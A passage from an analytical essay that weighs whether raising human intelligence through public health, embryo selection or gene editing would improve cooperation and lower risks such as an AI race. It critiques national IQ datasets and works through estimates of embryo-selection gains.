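Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found almost no link between members' average IQ and how well groups solved problems together. Across five samples totalling 366 groups, the correlation was 0.06, so average IQ accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in performance. The plausible range was −0.08 to 0.20, which is compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one.

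That figure should not outweigh all the earlier research. Rowe and colleagues report that three previous meta-analyses had found an average correlation of 0.28, which would account for about 8 percent of the variation. Their own five samples came from a narrower body of work on "collective intelligence", the idea that a group has a general ability distinct from its members' IQs. Most of those studies were too small to detect the relationships they tested, and Rowe and colleagues still recommend individual IQ tests over measures of collective intelligence. The groups were also working towards a shared result rather than facing a prisoner's dilemma, and a team can cooperate perfectly and still fail to solve a problem.

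### From student games to real rivals

Student games can show how rules and partners affect behaviour, because researchers can change the payoffs, the value of δ or the mixture of players. They are less informative about the effect of intelligence, because researchers cannot assign it at random. High scorers may differ from low scorers in ways the questionnaires did not measure. University students also cover a narrower range of ability than the whole population, which can hide a relationship that exists in that population.

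The stakes may matter even more. A student at Warwick gave up less than a penny by not betraying a partner, whereas an AI company that keeps to a slowdown might give up a dominant position in its industry. If the reward for defecting alone rose from 50 points to 80 and the other payoffs stayed the same, cooperation would be sustainable only if the probability of the game continuing, δ, were at least (80 − 48)/(80 − 25), or about 0.58. Cooperation could still last with a δ of 0.75, but not with a δ of 0.5. In the second case, even the most intelligent players would have no selfish reason to cooperate unless they changed the game, for example by agreeing on penalties.

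The students could also learn from failure. They played dozens of short games, saw exactly what each partner had done, and started again with a new partner after a betrayal. Companies in a race may not know what their rivals have done, and a catastrophe would leave no later rounds for punishing anyone. The groups at Warwick grew apart through practice, which people would not get with a decision they make only once.

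Companies and governments also keep records, employ lawyers and require several people to approve a decision, which helps them avoid mistakes that a student in an experiment might make. David Cooper and John Kagel found in 2023 that teams cooperated more than individuals in repeated games. If intelligence promotes cooperation mainly by reducing lapses of memory and attention, it may matter less in organisations that already guard against them. It could matter more where one leader has to react quickly in a crisis.

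Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. Gill and Rosokha cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, which found that petrol station managers with greater cognitive skill set higher prices, perhaps because they foresaw that rivals would match any cut. These managers avoided a price war at their customers' expense. AI companies could similarly cooperate to resist regulation.

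Finally, the experiments compared groups that were far apart in ability. In Heidelberg, the low scorers had IQs of 76 to 106 and the high scorers 102 to 127. A programme that raised everyone's score by three points would produce a much smaller difference and would leave people of different abilities mixed together as they are now.

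## Do societies cooperate better when average ability rises?

Garett Jones, who compared cooperation at American colleges, thinks a similar pattern holds for whole countries. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), he calls a nation's shared ability its "Hive Mind" and argues that a country's average test score matters far more for its prosperity than a person's score matters for their own income. If he is right, a programme that raised everyone's score by only three points could have large effects.

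Within a country, people who score 15 IQ points higher earn about 15 percent more. Countries whose average score is 15 points higher are about 150 percent more productive. If both relationships were causal and held at every level, a three-point gain for one person would raise that person's wage by about 3 percent, while the same gain for everyone would raise the country's productivity by about 20 percent.

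Jones attributes the gap to the benefits that able people bring to others. Able people tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines and buildings that make other workers more productive. A patient politician also has more reason to refuse a bribe, because he takes the risk of exposure years later more seriously.

He also expects people in more able populations to trust one another more, and compares much of politics to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, a party that loses an election has to accept the result, and generals have to refrain from a coup. A commenter on the economics site Econlib suggested that people behave better among clever neighbours because clever people are harder to cheat: "Your high IQ doesn't make you more honest; it makes me more honest."

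Jones also expects able voters to choose better policies. He cites a study in which Americans who did well on a vocabulary test were more likely to favour free markets, as most economists do. Favouring free markets counts as better voting only if the economists are right, and it is weak evidence of how the same people would vote on an arms treaty.

Finally, some products are worthless if anyone makes a mistake. If a job has 100 steps and workers get each one right 99 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Small differences in skill can therefore produce large differences in output.

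In *Hive Mind*, Jones describes two bargaining experiments that are closer to diplomacy. When business students haggled over the price of tin, those with higher admissions-test scores did no better than others. But when they negotiated a complicated contract between a shopping-mall developer and a department store, pairs with higher average scores found more ways to benefit both sides.

Jones writes mainly about prosperity. Bayesian Investor's *Hive Mind* (2016), a review of Jones's book, extends the argument to existential risk, suggesting that more cooperation would reduce war and the danger of a nanotechnology arms race. But people who cooperate well within a country may still compete fiercely with other countries. The United States, for example, was rich and comparatively well governed in 1960, when it had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

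### How reliable are the national averages?

Jones compared countries using national IQ averages compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who first published a set of them in 2002. The demographer Rebecca Sear (2023), in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research*, calls the dataset bad science. Lynn estimated Eritrea's average entirely from children in orphanages and Angola's from 19 people. His average for sub-Saharan Africa was 70, which would imply that a large share of the population had trouble leading an ordinary life without help. He never explained how he chose his samples, and a review of the African research found that the samples he included had scored lower than those he left out.

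Better samples would not make the scores comparable. Sear points out that every cognitive test makes cultural assumptions and that people with little schooling are at a disadvantage. Jones's own paper describes how researchers studying arsenic in Bangladesh used only the parts of a standard test that seemed to suit local children, and replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute". Even then they were reluctant to report the results in IQ points, because nobody had established what a typical Bangladeshi child would score.

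Jones replied to some of these concerns in 2011, noting that Lynn's later estimates usually drew on more than one study per country and that the estimates agree fairly well with international tests of mathematics and science. This agreement suggests that the figures are not pure noise. But it does not show that either kind of test measures a general ability independent of schooling, because good schools would raise scores on both.

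Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that Sear has identified 174 studies that use Lynn's data and has written to 18 journals about them. Two papers have been retracted as a result. Jones had cited one of them, which linked national scores to infectious disease and is the subject of Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024). The statistician Jelte Wicherts, who co-wrote a 2010 critique of the African figures, says the updated database still has many of the original flaws.

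Lynn's data cannot support his claim that genes explain the differences between regions. Even Warne (2022), who defends the use of national averages, writes that the dataset cannot by itself explain why countries differ. A gap between two averages may come from schooling, health, unfamiliar test questions or the choice of sample.

### Which way does the influence run?

Even if the figures are accurate, there may be a simpler reason why scores predict more for nations than for individuals. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Jones's book on Slate Star Codex, suggested that differences in luck, health and choice of career affect individual incomes but largely cancel out in an average over millions of people. That would explain why the correlation is stronger across countries, but not why the same 15 points go with 150 percent more output instead of 15 percent.

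Countries with high scores also tend to have better schools, safer water and less corrupt governments, any of which could raise both scores and incomes and so explain the link between them. Jones builds on work on school tests by the economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who thought simple comparisons between countries overstated the effect of test scores on growth.

Alexander's main complaint was that Jones had not ruled out reverse causation, in which wealth raises test scores by paying for food, medicine and schools. Jones replied to a similar criticism in the comments on Econlib that causation goes both ways, as it does between health and income. His best evidence is that East Asian countries already had high scores in the 1960s, before most of them became rich. He also found that the 1973 jump in oil prices did not raise scores in oil-exporting countries even decades later, though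 he calls those data thin.

The East Asian argument requires accurate scores from the decades before growth. The demographer Lyman Stone points out that estimates in the national database range from 97 to 123 for Singapore and from 105 to 114 for Hong Kong. Either ability changed remarkably fast, which would make it far less stable than Jones assumes, or the margins of error are very large, which would make the early scores poor evidence of ability before growth.

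Kreiter, Neipp and Wongupparaj (2026), in *Investigating the Relationship Between National Wealth and National IQ*, tried to separate cause from effect by following 86 countries that were all poor in 1974. The correlation between a country's average IQ and its later growth in income was 0.43 after ten years and 0.74 after 49. They conclude that ability helped to cause the growth. However, the higher-scoring half already had average incomes about 70 percent above those of the lower half. The IQ estimates come from a 2019 version of Lynn's dataset, which fills gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. Many of the scores may also reflect growth that had already happened. Countries with low incomes can also differ in schooling, government and exposure to war.

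Institutions can change a country's fortunes without its people changing first. North and South Korea had one population until 1945. The South then became rich while the North stayed poor. This does not rule out an effect of ability, but it shows that comparing countries by average ability can leave out a large effect of institutions.

### The twentieth century as a test

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, according to two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after the philosopher James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. At that rate, a person with an average score in 2000 would have scored about 130 by the standards of 1900. If higher scores made countries cooperate better, there should be some sign of it in the history of that century.

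Governments have a mixed record of cooperating against global threats. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from a handful in 1945 to about 70,000 in 1986, then fell by more than four-fifths. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 percent.

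These events cannot settle the question, because nobody can observe the same century without the rise in scores. Weapons became far more destructive and the number of independent states more than tripled, so cooperation may have become harder even as people became better at it. The successes could equally have had other causes, such as fear of nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis. Major treaties are also too few to show a statistical pattern.

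Surveys of trust provide a somewhat better test, because they cover many years and countries. In the United States, the share of people who said that most others can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018, although test scores rose for most of that time. In Denmark, the share rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009, and kept rising after conscripts' test scores peaked in the late 1990s. Whatever drove these changes was strong enough to hide any effect of ability.

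It is also unclear how far ability rose. Flynn thought that modern life had trained people in the kind of abstract classification that raises test scores, without making them more intelligent in general. Norway has given conscripts much the same test since 1954, and Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that most of the rise in scores came from one part, in which people complete patterns of figures. *To g or Not to g?*, an American study of children tested between 1957 and 1999, also found that gains differed greatly between parts of the test and were not closely related to how well each part measured general ability. If people mainly became better at certain puzzles, there was less reason to expect better treaties.

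### Is inherited ability declining?

Some advocates of eugenics say selection is urgent because less educated people have more children, so inherited ability falls with each generation. Muller made a version of this argument when he warned about modern medicine. Geneticists can now measure part of the trend directly.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a polygenic score for education for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, and birth records implied nearly the same rate. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, compared with an average of 2.84. Both men and women with higher scores had their children later.

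In a smaller group of 1,577 people who had taken an IQ test, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with an IQ 3.8 points higher. The decline in the score therefore corresponded to a loss of 0.038 IQ points per decade, or less than half a point per century.

The true figure could be larger, because the score explained only 3.74 percent of the differences in education. If all the relevant variants together explain 30 percent, and the unmeasured ones affect IQ and family size in the same way, the decline would be 0.038 × 30/3.74, or about 0.30 points per decade. That extrapolates to three points per century, a tenth of the rate at which the Flynn effect raised scores.

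The trend also depends on social conditions. Kong and colleagues found that when they excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores were no longer related to how many children they had. The trend might therefore weaken without anyone trying to influence it if fewer people became parents very young. Other countries differ from Iceland. In several Nordic populations, education is related to family size in opposite directions for men and women, according to research cited in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*.

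The claim of genetic decline drew more attention when test scores began to fall in several European countries. In Norway, average scores rose among men born from 1962 to 1975 and fell among those born later. One theory was that improvements in schools and nutrition had been hiding a genetic decline, which became visible when those improvements stopped.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers to test the theory that average scores fell because less able parents were having more children. That would change the mix of families, but it would not make younger brothers score lower than older ones, since brothers inherit their genes from the same parents and neither gets a better selection on average. Using conscription scores for Norwegian men born from 1962 to 1991, they found the rise, the turning point and the fall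 all within families.

Younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones, so the researchers had to separate the effect of birth order from that of birth year. With their simplest method, they found a smaller decline within families than across them. The two declines matched once they allowed for changes in the birth-order gap and for the growing number of low-scoring men missing from the data. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that men with higher scores in these records had more children. The study did not identify which environmental change caused the decline.

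The Icelandic and Norwegian results are compatible, and neither is evidence of a genetic emergency. A genetic decline at Iceland's rate would have lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.9 points over three decades, a change that would be hard to notice among larger environmental changes. Nordmo and colleagues add that the Norwegian fall came mainly from the vocabulary and arithmetic questions and did not reflect a loss of general ability. Such claims are hard to check because the military keeps its test confidential. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, advise caution about any long-term trend based on these tests until researchers validate them again.

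### What iodine, lead removal and schooling achieve

In his 2011 paper, Jones suggested that a country could raise its average ability by admitting more highly skilled immigrants. That would move ability from one country to another without directly adding to the world's total. Public-health measures and schooling could raise ability everywhere, and good evidence supports some of them.

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a baby's brain needs to develop. American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born before and after that date, in areas with little natural iodine and areas with enough. They did not have the men's test scores, so they used records of who had joined the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, which took recruits with higher scores. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points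 in the most deficient quarter of the population, or three to four points averaged over the whole country. The sudden change also increased deaths from thyroid disease among older people.

The size of that estimate depends on how closely assignment to the air forces followed test scores. In a smaller but more direct test, Michael Zimmermann and colleagues gave iodised oil or a placebo to 310 moderately iodine-deficient schoolchildren in Albania. After 24 weeks, the children who received iodine did better on four of seven cognitive tests. Neither result implies that extra iodine would help people who already get enough.

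Lead damages the developing brain. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven long-term studies of 1,333 children and adjusted for factors such as the mother's IQ and the quality of the home. Children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about four IQ points lower than those with 2.4. An increase from 10 to 30 micrograms lowered scores by only about three more points, so even low exposure matters. Jones uses a study in the Philippines to calculate that the average child in the sample, who had about seven micrograms, may have lost 15 points. The pooled studies suggest that this estimate is much too high.

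Preventing lead exposure works better than treating it. In an American trial, doctors gave 780 young children with high lead levels either a placebo or succimer, a drug that removes lead from the blood. The drug lowered their lead levels but did not improve their test scores. Petrol was once a major source of exposure. In 2022, Michael McFarland and colleagues combined blood tests with records of petrol use and estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. The estimate comes from a model of past losses rather than an experiment, but it suggests that banning leaded petrol raised average IQ by about as much as some advocates hope to raise it with genetic selection.

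Norway's local authorities raised minimum schooling from seven years to nine at different times between 1955 and 1972, so Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway could compare boys under the old and new rules. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ at about age 19 by 3.7 points. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob later combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found gains of one to five IQ points per year of education, depending on the research design.

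Jones says such gains may be "hollow", meaning that pupils get better at particular test questions but not at solving problems in general. Ritchie and colleagues later studied Scots tested at 11 and again at 70, and found that education was linked more to specific skills than to general ability, which supports this view. But specific skills can still be useful, since a voter who can follow an argument about probability may judge a risk better even if her general ability is unchanged.

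None of this research measured whether people became more cooperative, and the evidence on related behaviour, such as voting, is uneven. Kevin Milligan, Enrico Moretti and Philip Oreopoulos studied changes in school-leaving laws and found that extra schooling made Americans more likely to vote but had little effect on voting in Britain. Americans often had to register themselves, while British officials helped to register voters, so the effect of schooling may have depended on how difficult it was to register.

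These public health measures are worthwhile for the children they help, even if they do not reduce existential risk, and they do not depend on IVF. But those children must grow up before they can vote or negotiate, so the measures have much of the same timing problem as genetic proposals.

### What treaties depend on

Jones thinks able people cooperate because they see that it benefits them, but Alexander objects that cooperation may not benefit them in politics. A president limited to one four-year term can take bribes and leave before the damage appears. One official among thousands gains little from honest work if the benefits spread across the whole country. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib, agrees that officials lack the incentive to serve the public however clever they are. A commenter replied that many people work hard without any financial reward. This is true, but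 it depends more on their motives than on their intelligence.

The history of arms control shows that cooperation depends heavily on whether countries can check one another. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which employed many gifted scientists. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The right to inspect expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

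Incentives help explain why governments did better on ozone than on climate. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and substitutes were available or close to it. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later agreed to cover poorer countries' switching costs. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, so the collective action problem is much harder to solve. Largely the same governments negotiated the ozone and climate agreements within five years of each other, so average ability cannot explain why one worked so much better.

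Cooperation also depends on leaders. Soviet governments resisted intrusive inspections for decades until Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, accepted them. The average ability of the Soviet population had not noticeably risen in that time.

Jones accepts that elites may matter more than the average. He and Niklas Potrafke found that the scores of a country's top 5 percent predicted the protection of property rights better than the national average did. The shopping-mall experiment also suggests that skilled negotiators could find better terms in a complicated treaty. Scientists, in turn, have to invent the inspection methods. An agreement to slow down AI might require a few thousand of these negotiators and scientists, whom governments could recruit from the existing population. A higher average could still help if it made voters more willing to reward leaders who keep such agreements,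 but the studies of national test scores do not measure that.

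## How much could selection change a population, and how soon?

How far selection could change a population depends on how heritable the trait is, how strongly people select for it, and how many take part. One benchmark is iodised salt, which raised the average IQ of Americans by an estimated three to four points within a generation.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the formula R = h²S. The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the population average. The response, R, is how far their children's average lies above the population average. Narrow-sense heritability, h², counts only genetic effects that add together, because each parent passes on only half of their genes and favourable combinations break up between generations.

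Suppose heritability is 0.5 and the people who become parents have an average IQ of 110 in a population that averages 100. The parents' advantage (S) is 10 points, and multiplying it by heritability gives a gain (R) of 5, so the children average 105. The parents' other five points came from upbringing, luck and gene combinations that they could not pass on intact.

Galton wanted to raise the population's average to that of its better half, which is 12 IQ points above the mean if scores follow a bell curve. At a heritability of 0.5, barring the other half from having children would raise the next generation's average by six points, half of Galton's target. Some recent whole-genome studies suggest a heritability closer to 0.35, which would reduce the gain to about four points.

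Milder policies have much smaller effects, so a programme that works by changing who has children cannot be both mild and fast. Suppose an incentive changed who had children just enough to raise the average parent's IQ by one point. The next generation would gain half a point, which would take almost 30 years. The Flynn effect raised scores by half a point in about 20 months.

### Choosing among embryos

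Embryo selection partly avoids this dilemma, because couples choose among their own potential children and nobody has to remain childless. But they can select only on the differences within one family.

The expected gain depends on R², the share of the variation in IQ that a polygenic score causally predicts. (This R² is a squared correlation, unrelated to the breeder's R.) It includes only causal prediction because a score can also predict IQ by picking up signs of a prosperous home, which doesn't help a couple choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same home.

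IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so across the population the predicted part of IQ has a variance of 15² × R². Siblings have half the population's variance in scores, which makes the standard deviation among one couple's embryos 15 × √(R²/2). The top-scoring embryo will on average be i(*n*) of these standard deviations above the family's mean, where i(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives

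expected gain = i(*n*) × 15 × √(R²/2).

For five embryos, i(*n*) is about 1.16. If R² is 0.10, choosing the top-scoring embryo rather than a random one yields a gain of 1.16 × 15 × √0.05, or about 3.9 IQ points. The table shows the gain for other numbers of embryos and levels of accuracy.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
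| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Adding more embryos to choose from helps less and less. Choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60 percent. Improving the genetic score helps more steadily, but the score has to explain four times as much of the variation in a trait to double the gain.

### From one family to a whole generation

The effect on a population is far smaller than the effect on a family. If 3 percent of births followed this kind of selection, that birth cohort's average would rise by 0.03 × 3.9, or about 0.12 points. About 2 percent of American babies are now conceived through IVF, so reaching 3 percent would require more couples to use IVF than do today, and all of them to select for intelligence. The same uptake in each generation would add roughly 0.04 points per decade, about enough to cancel the genetic decline that Kong and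 colleagues measured directly in Iceland.

If every couple selected embryos, the cohort's average would rise by the full 3.9 IQ points. Adding iodine to salt achieved roughly the same gain and was much simpler than universal selection, which would require every pregnancy to begin with IVF.

Selection has a larger effect on the number of people with very high scores. In a group whose average has risen by four points, about 31 people in 10,000 score above 145, more than twice the usual 13. In a country with 3.6 million births a year, 3 percent of births is 108,000 children. Raising their average by four points would add about 190 people above 145 to the 4,900 or so expected without selection, an increase of 4 percent across the whole cohort.

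Even within the selected group, the doubling represents a small change. Most of the additional people would otherwise have scored between 141 and 145, and moving from 143 to 147 does not make a person different in kind. The effect also falls far short of the IQs of about 205 that Benson-Tilsen wants. After a four-point shift, fewer than one person in 100 billion would reach that level by chance.

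### How accurate are the scores?

The result of this calculation depends heavily on R². In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They simulated embryos from random pairs of the men's genomes and picked the highest-scoring embryo from each pair. The average gain was about three points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, close to what the formula gives.

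The gain for any one family could differ widely from the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a more favourable case, in which the score explained 15 percent of the variation, average parents had ten embryos, and scientists could also predict every other inherited influence on the child. The chosen child's expected IQ was about 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125. About one such child in four would score below 100.

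The researchers also checked 28 large families, with almost ten children on average, whose children had already grown up. They used height, which scores predict much better than they predict IQ. According to *Questions and answers on our paper*, which the same team wrote for the public, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. That is better than the roughly one in ten expected by chance, but it is not a reliable forecast.

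The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimated the most that any score of this type could achieve. A large study of siblings had found that common genetic variants account for about 14 percent of the variation in IQ after removing the effects of family background. Using a perfect score built from those variants to choose among ten embryos would gain about six IQ points. For comparison, Gusev notes that one person's IQ score differs by eight points on average between two tests taken a month apart. This comparison is fair for a single child but less informative about a population, because random variation between tests averages out over many people and a genetic shift does not.

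Two companies now claim to have reached or passed this ceiling. Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a 13-question reasoning test. A sibling whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.355 standard deviations better on the test. Squaring that figure gives an R² of about 0.13, which implies an expected gain of 4.4 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos.

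Herasight then corrected for measurement error in the test. The scores of people who take it twice have a correlation of only about 0.61, and this noise hides part of the link between genes and ability. The correction raises the figure of 0.355 to 0.456, R² to about 0.21, and the gain from five embryos to 5.6 points. It is reasonable in principle, because an embryo's genes affect the ability itself and not the chance variation in a single test score. The corrected figure depends heavily on the estimate of the test's reliability, but 736 pairs of American children, who had taken a longer set of tests that needed less correction, gave a fairly similar result of 0.41.

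Much of the apparent conflict with Gusev arises because his 14 percent figure lacks the same correction for test error. If the tests behind his figure were as unreliable as the British one, the corrected ceiling would be about 23 percent.

One reason for caution is still that Herasight has not fully published how it builds its score, so nobody outside the company can recompute it, although the company reports that a score made from public data behaves similarly. Another is that Herasight's score lost only about an eighth of its predictive strength when the comparison moved from unrelated people to siblings, while *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) found a larger drop in another group.

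### A gap is not a gain

The second company, Nucleus Genomics, presented new models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* cites the company's technical document as saying that the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. For five embryos the difference would be 10.8 points.

These are gaps between the best and the worst embryo. Parents who did not select would get an average embryo, so the gain from selection is half the gap, or 7.2 points from ten embryos and 5.4 from five. Both numbers fit the formula above if R² is 0.19, which is the share of the variation that Nucleus says its model explained among about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. The company's arithmetic is therefore consistent, but whether 19 percent is right remains an open question. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed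 startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside analysis that puts the real advantage closer to five points, and gives the price as about $6,000 on top of IVF.

| Estimate | R² | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.04 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 0.13 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Herasight, corrected for test error | 0.21 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
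| Nucleus | 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The estimates differ less than the argument between the companies and their critics suggests. Polygenic scores have improved a good deal since 2019, and a gain of four to six IQ points from choosing among five embryos now looks plausible for couples of European ancestry. Nobody has confirmed this gain in children born from selected embryos, because none of them are old enough to test.

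The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, ruled in September that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its embryo screening for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. According to Radar Digital, the watchdog found no proof that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult.

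That finding is compatible with a real average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, a score with an R² of 0.19 would pick the abler of two siblings about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Selection over a million births would raise the average noticeably, but a couple choosing between two embryos would have more than a one-in-three chance of picking the less able one.

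In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening had too little evidence of benefit and safety for clinics to offer it, and that selecting for intelligence or height lay outside reproductive medicine. A year later, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents "have your best baby"* listed intelligence among the predictions Nucleus offers.

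### What shrinks the gain in practice

The formula assumes that the embryo with the best score becomes a child, which often does not happen. A typical round of IVF yields three to eight viable embryos, fewer for older women, and many embryos fail to implant or are lost to miscarriage. The parents then move to their second choice, and perhaps their third.

Suppose a couple have five embryos and each transfer has a 40 percent chance of leading to a birth. If they transfer the embryos one at a time, highest score first, until they have a baby, the expected gain at an R² of 0.10 falls from 3.9 IQ points to about 1.7. The writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses in more detail in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using records from two groups of IVF patients. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, the gain of about three points from ten embryos shrank to 0.39 points in one group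 and 0.68 in the other. The accuracy that Herasight and Nucleus report would raise those figures to between 1 and 1.7 points.

Selecting for IQ can also conflict with selecting the embryo most likely to survive. Clinics usually transfer the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope, which may not be the one with the highest score. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing cycles*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that the embryos chosen by appearance and by score typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking.

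The gain from selection depends heavily on ancestry. Most scores come from studies of people of European descent, and many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with one that does. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations. In Herasight's American data, the score kept 89 percent of its strength among Hispanic children, 66 percent among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans. A gain of 5.6 points from five embryos would fall to about 3.7 points for an African American couple and 3.3 for an East Asian American one. Since most of the world's people are not of European descent, using today's scores worldwide would achieve less than the figures for people of European descent suggest.

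Parents also care about more than intelligence. If a couple give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. They may well put disease first, since the advertised reductions in risk sound far more impressive than a gain of five IQ points. In *Genomics Goes Public*, a 2025 press release, Nucleus Genomics promises couples with five embryos that it can cut the risk of common diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes by more than 50 percent.

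Gusev explains why such percentages can mislead. In his simulation, choosing among ten embryos lowers a child's expected body mass index by only one or two points but cuts the risk of severe obesity (an index above 40) by almost 45 percent. Many of the people who avoid the diagnosis end up just below 40 and are hardly healthier. Avoiding the diagnosis matters much more for cancer, because a person either has a tumour or does not.

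Selecting for one trait may unintentionally change others. Karavani's team point out that genetic variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to higher risks of anorexia and autism. Herasight looked for such effects in more than 5,600 American children and found mostly favourable ones, including fewer attention problems and no increase in autistic symptoms. This is mildly reassuring, but the children were nine or ten years old, too young for most cases of anorexia to have appeared. The company also compared children from different families for this test, so some of the benefits may come from their homes.

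Gusev also discusses a study that compared how genetic variants affect the people who inherit them with how the same variants in a parent appear to affect the child. For cognitive ability, the two effects had a correlation of −0.59, meaning that variants associated with higher ability in the children who inherited them tended to be associated with lower ability in children when only the parent carried them. Taken literally, this suggests that children selected for intelligence might grow up to be parents who lower their own children's cognitive ability. Gusev thinks some unknown bias in the data is much more likely. But if geneticists cannot yet explain this pattern, they cannot be confident about the effects of several generations of selection.

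### Many rounds of selection without any births

Larger gains would require many more embryos or a way to change them. Doctors cannot safely collect hundreds of eggs from one woman, but laboratories might eventually grow eggs from skin cells. With 500 embryos and an R² of 0.20, the top-scoring one would be about 14 points above average.

Iterated embryo selection would produce larger gains. Technicians would turn cells from several donors into eggs and sperm, combine them, and test the resulting embryos. They would then turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm and repeat the process, instead of implanting those embryos. Choosing the best of ten embryos at an R² of 0.10 would add about five points per round, so five rounds might add about 25, without waiting for anyone to grow up between rounds. Branwen suggests that a dozen rounds might take only a year.

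Each round of selection would add less than the one before, because selection uses up the genetic variation it works on and a score becomes less accurate as the embryos' genomes grow less like those of the people in the studies behind it. The child would also have genes from many donors, so the intended parents might be only distantly related to the child unless technicians added another round to bring back their genes.

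Cells carry chemical marks that determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm each need their own pattern of marks to produce a healthy baby. Cells kept in a dish for a long time tend to lose the right pattern. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that correcting these marks is the main obstacle, and that polygenic scores are already good enough. He thinks several routes are plausible within two decades, for much less than the cost of the Manhattan Project.

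Japanese researchers produced healthy mice from laboratory-grown eggs in 2016, although very few of the embryos survived. This has proved harder with human cells. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon made 82 human eggs by placing the nuclei of skin cells in donor eggs. After fertilisation, about 9 percent grew for six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection would require producing eggs in the laboratory almost perfectly many times in a row.

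### Editing embryos

Gene editing changes chosen variants directly, whereas selection is limited to the variants that embryos happen to inherit. *How to Make Superbabies*, whose author runs a company in the field, estimates that 500 edits could raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, compared with 12 points for choosing the best of 500 embryos. The author cites chickens as evidence that so much variation is available. Breeders have made them about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants. Those chickens are not very healthy, which the author blames on breeders who cared little about health.

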